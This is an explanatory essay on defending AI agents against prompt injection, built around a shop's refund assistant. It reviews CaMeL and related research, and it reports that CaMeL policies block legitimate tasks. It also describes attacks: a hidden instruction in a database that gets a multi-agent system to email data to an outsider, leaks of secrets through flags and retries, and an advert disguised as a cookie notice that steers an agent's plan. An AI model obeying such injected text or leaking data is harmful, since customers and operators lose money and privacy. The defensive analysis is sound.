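Suppose the code allows a refund only to the original card and only up to the order price. The second rule needs some care. If the order cost £60 and the code checks each refund separately, the assistant could refund £40 twice. The code should therefore keep a running total and require that

already refunded + new refund ≤ order price

It must also check and update the total in one step, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both pass.

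| Outcome | Still possible under the two rules? |
|---|---|
| A payment to any card other than the one that paid for the order | No |
| A £600 refund on a £60 order | No |
| Several refunds that add up to more than the order price | No |
| A £60 refund for an item the customer kept | Yes |
| No refund for a customer who is owed one | Yes |
| A reply with the wrong returns deadline | Yes |
| A reply with another customer's address | Yes |

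Tuesday's attack would still work, because the attacker had bought something and would gladly accept a refund to the same card. The two rules only limit the loss to the order price. Requiring a recorded return would stop that attack, but the assistant could still refund an item returned too late unless the code also checked the date. Payment rules don't affect what the assistant writes, so protecting the address requires a separate control on order lookups.

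### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the same idea to an agent's whole task. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the agent into two models. CaMeL trusts its user's request, but the shop cannot trust a customer's email, so the request would have to be the shop's own instruction to handle a complaint. The system would then work as follows:

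1. A privileged model receives the instruction and a list of tools, but never sees the email. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from the email, such as the order number, a quarantined model reads the email and returns the value. The quarantined model has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits these labels.
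4. Before each tool call, small policy functions inspect the arguments and their labels and then allow or deny the call.

A hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it cannot add a refund to a program that contains none. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow a plan determined by trusted information.

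The email can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the program pays based on the email's claim that the customer has returned the item, the attacker only has to make that claim. The program should check the warehouse's records instead. The policy functions handle other wrong values, for example by denying a lookup if the order does not belong to the sender.

### How well CaMeL works

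Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data they read. Several agents shared each task. The table shows how often attacks succeeded across 949 attacked runs for each model and configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
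| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so a score of zero on this benchmark does not show that a system is guaranteed to resist attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks might have succeeded. The better evidence for CaMeL is the reasoning about its design, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

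*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL maintains comparable task performance, but other tests showed substantial losses. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They left out the policy functions in step 4, and including these can make the loss larger. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), switching them on halves the number of tasks that CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking section.

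CaMeL can also block legitimate work. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of them. At least 17 of the others failed because the policies blocked the plan, and in 22 cases the plan was allowed but did not do what the user wanted.

### Gaps between agents and in the tracking

In the table, all the attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent reads the applicant database, which contains a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as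 coming from its trusted user, so it plans to email the outsider as well as the colleague.

The shop would have the same problem if one agent summarised complaints and another issued refunds. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that some request can cause this problem in any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, if the agents can pass results to each other freely. They propose sending instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. This extension lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

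The labels can also miss a leak. In a slightly simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a public flag to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low, and sends an email if the flag is still "rich". When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret. The program then sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's retry mechanism can leak a secret one bit at a time, because whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret.

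CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every leak. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference that ignores differences in whether the program finishes. The model can sample as usual, which shows that a strong guarantee does not require a repeatable model. Programmers can relax the rules where a task requires it, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find. In the banking test, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against an agent written in this language, so the theorem does not rule out everything that the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

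CaMeL also checks its policies against only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their software turns the plan into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. The shop could use it to require that every refund follows a returns lookup, or that every complaint gets a reply or goes to an employee. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, the software caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

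### Authenticated prompts and context

An agent often writes new prompts for itself or for other agents as it works, and one of these might ask for more access than the user intended. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, attach a signed list of permissions to every prompt. A new prompt gets only what its parent prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow:

allowed(new) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

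Anything one prompt forbids stays forbidden in later prompts. If the first prompt allows the assistant to read only order A173, no later prompt can give it access to order A174, however the model words that prompt. This is the core of the paper's four theorems, and it holds because an intersection of sets is never larger than any of those sets.

The agent's stored history has a similar protection. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so if anyone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. The history can also hold signed proof that a step took place, and a tool can require that proof before it runs. For example, the payment program could require proof that the assistant had looked up the return.

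These guarantees assume that attackers cannot break the cryptography, tamper with the registry of agents or compromise the company that provides the model. Rajagopalan and Rao say that their method does not prevent misuse of legitimate permissions. If the email tool fetches a message with a hidden instruction, the system will sign and store that message like any other, and the instruction may still lead the assistant to issue a refund within its limits.

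Rajagopalan and Rao tested six categories of attack themselves and report 100% detection, no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. They give one representative attack for each category and promise the full evaluation in a later version. Blocking six attacks out of six would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 39%. The paper gives no task-completion rates, so the loss of usefulness is unknown. Detecting one category, in which an attacker rephrases a forbidden request, relies on a model that scores how far a prompt has drifted from the user's original request. Rajagopalan and Rao describe this score as deterministic, but it can still be wrong.

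The paper names policy writing as the biggest limitation, and one of its examples illustrates the problem. It shows a rule against file names that match "\*credential\*" blocking a file called "cred.txt", which would not match under ordinary wildcard matching. The theorems guarantee that the rule would apply unchanged to every later prompt, but the file would remain readable if the list of permissions allowed it.

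### A solver that checks each action

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The agent must submit each action in a fixed format, such as "transfer" with an amount. Ordinary code translates this into a formula and combines it with the current state and the security rules. If the conditions contradict each other, the action does not run.

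In the main example, an agent may transfer at most 500 in total per day, and only someone with a high privilege level may change that limit. Splitting a large transfer into small ones fails at the first transfer that would take the total above 500. The agent also cannot change the limit beforehand, because it lacks the privilege.

The general proof is by induction. The system starts in a state that obeys the rules. At each step, the solver either blocks the action, which leaves the state as it was, or allows an action whose result also obeys the rules. Every state the system can reach therefore obeys the rules. The proof treats the model as an attacker and does not use the model's probabilities.

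The proof needs three assumptions:

- Every action goes through the solver.
- The agent cannot change the rules or the recorded state.
- The formula describes everything relevant that the action will do.

The third is the hardest to ensure. The solver looks for any way to satisfy all the conditions, so if the formula left out the currency of a transfer, the solver could assume one that keeps the total below the limit. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they prove only that the agent never violates the written rules. Refunding an unreturned item complies with those rules if none of them forbids it.

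In tests of the transfer example, the solver made the right decision every time with all five models that produced usable results. When a language model judged the actions instead, accuracy ranged from 43.3% to 100%, depending on the model. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision and the judge about 15 seconds, but the solver's figure excludes the time needed to write and translate the action. Wu and colleagues call these tests illustrative.

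The solver rejected no legitimate transfers in this small example. But an agent can take only the kinds of action that someone has defined in advance, and the researchers consider the method better suited to a short list of non-negotiable rules than to broad business constraints. The shop's two refund rules are simple enough to write in a few lines of ordinary code, but a solver becomes more useful when many rules interact.

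### Fewer privileges, delays and human approval

Some simpler controls also work regardless of what the model writes. The shop can run the assistant on an isolated machine that can reach only the order database, the payment program and the mail server. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message.

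Least privilege limits what an attacker can steal. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While handling Ben's email, the assistant could do only what Ben can do when he logs in to the shop's website. It could not look up Ana's address, so no wording of Ben's email could extract it from her order record. The shop would still have to verify that the email came from Ben.

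The shop can make some actions reversible. If the payment program holds each refund for a day, an employee has time to cancel a suspicious one. But the shop cannot take back an address once it has been disclosed.

For serious and irreversible actions, the shop can require human approval. The employee must see the actual command, not just the assistant's summary, and the payment program must carry out exactly what the employee approved. Software can also check that a plan includes the approval step. Nikolaou and colleagues tested a rule that forbids an agent to disconnect a computer from the network before requesting approval. As written, the rule does not require that approval be granted, so the tools themselves would have to stop the plan after a refusal.

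Human approval is a fixed step, but the person's decision can vary. An employee who approves 200 routine refunds a day may stop reading them, so the shop should probably require approval only for large or unusual ones.

### A second model as approver

A second language model in place of the employee can reduce the number of forbidden refunds, but it has a failure rate of its own, so it can't guarantee that none get through. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that check what another model sees on a screen, and calls such defences "necessarily" probabilistic.

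Suppose the assistant requests a forbidden refund on 1% of attack emails, and the approver wrongly accepts 5% of forbidden requests in a separate test. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%. This is correct only if the approver also accepts 5% of the particular requests that the assistant makes in response to those emails. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(assistant fails) × P(approver fails, given that the assistant failed)

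The second factor could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the email fools the approver every time it fools the assistant, the combined rate is still 1%.

Even if the two models draw their random numbers independently, their failures are independent only for a given email. If p is the assistant's failure probability on an email and q is the approver's, the combined failure rate over all emails is the average of p × q. This equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of p and q, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If the same 1% of emails fool each model half the time and the rest never do, each model fails on 0.5% of emails. The product of these rates is 0.0025%, but both models fail on 0.25% of emails, 100 times as many.

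Correlated failures are likely when the approver is the same model, has similar training or reads the same email. Showing the approver only the requested action and the order record may help. An attacker can also look for emails that fool both models. Even if the combined rate is 0.05% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 39% chance of at least one payout.

Layers of ordinary code can share a weakness too. Rajagopalan and Rao claim that their five layers fail independently, but they do not measure this. In their example of a document that asks for a credentials file, the pattern filter and the signed permissions rely on the same list of forbidden names, so a name missing from that list gets past both layers. The shop would do better to combine controls that depend on different facts, such as the sender's identity, the warehouse's records and a daily limit on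 refunds.

### Can fixed rules handle open-ended tasks?

Strict rules work well for payments because "more than £60" has an exact meaning. They work less well for many of the assistant's other decisions, such as whether a scratched table counts as damaged or a loyal customer deserves an exception, because no database field holds the answer. The assistant may also need to read something before it can know what to do next. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when agents failed tasks under CaMeL, it was mostly because they had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

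One response is to write plans that cover more situations. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, which seem to need a fresh decision at every step. The planner writes a program with many branches before it sees anything, and a quarantined model describes what is on the screen. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, which is impressive for a planner that cannot see the screen, but few organizations would accept such a large loss.

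More branches also give an attacker more choices. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website while still following its plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that checks the agent's network requests, but leaves open how the defence could assess the meaning of free text or effects hidden behind an otherwise valid request.

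The objection is therefore strong for tasks whose outcome depends on meaning, but much weaker for the shop's refunds. The code can approve refunds that have a recorded return and send everything else to an employee, so a strict rule mainly causes extra work and slower replies. If most complaints need an exception, the assistant will save little time.

The wording of replies remains the hardest part to control. Code can insert the returns deadline from the shop's records, but the assistant may contradict it in the next sentence. The shop therefore has to rely on testing and monitoring, and decide whether it can accept the remaining errors. David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
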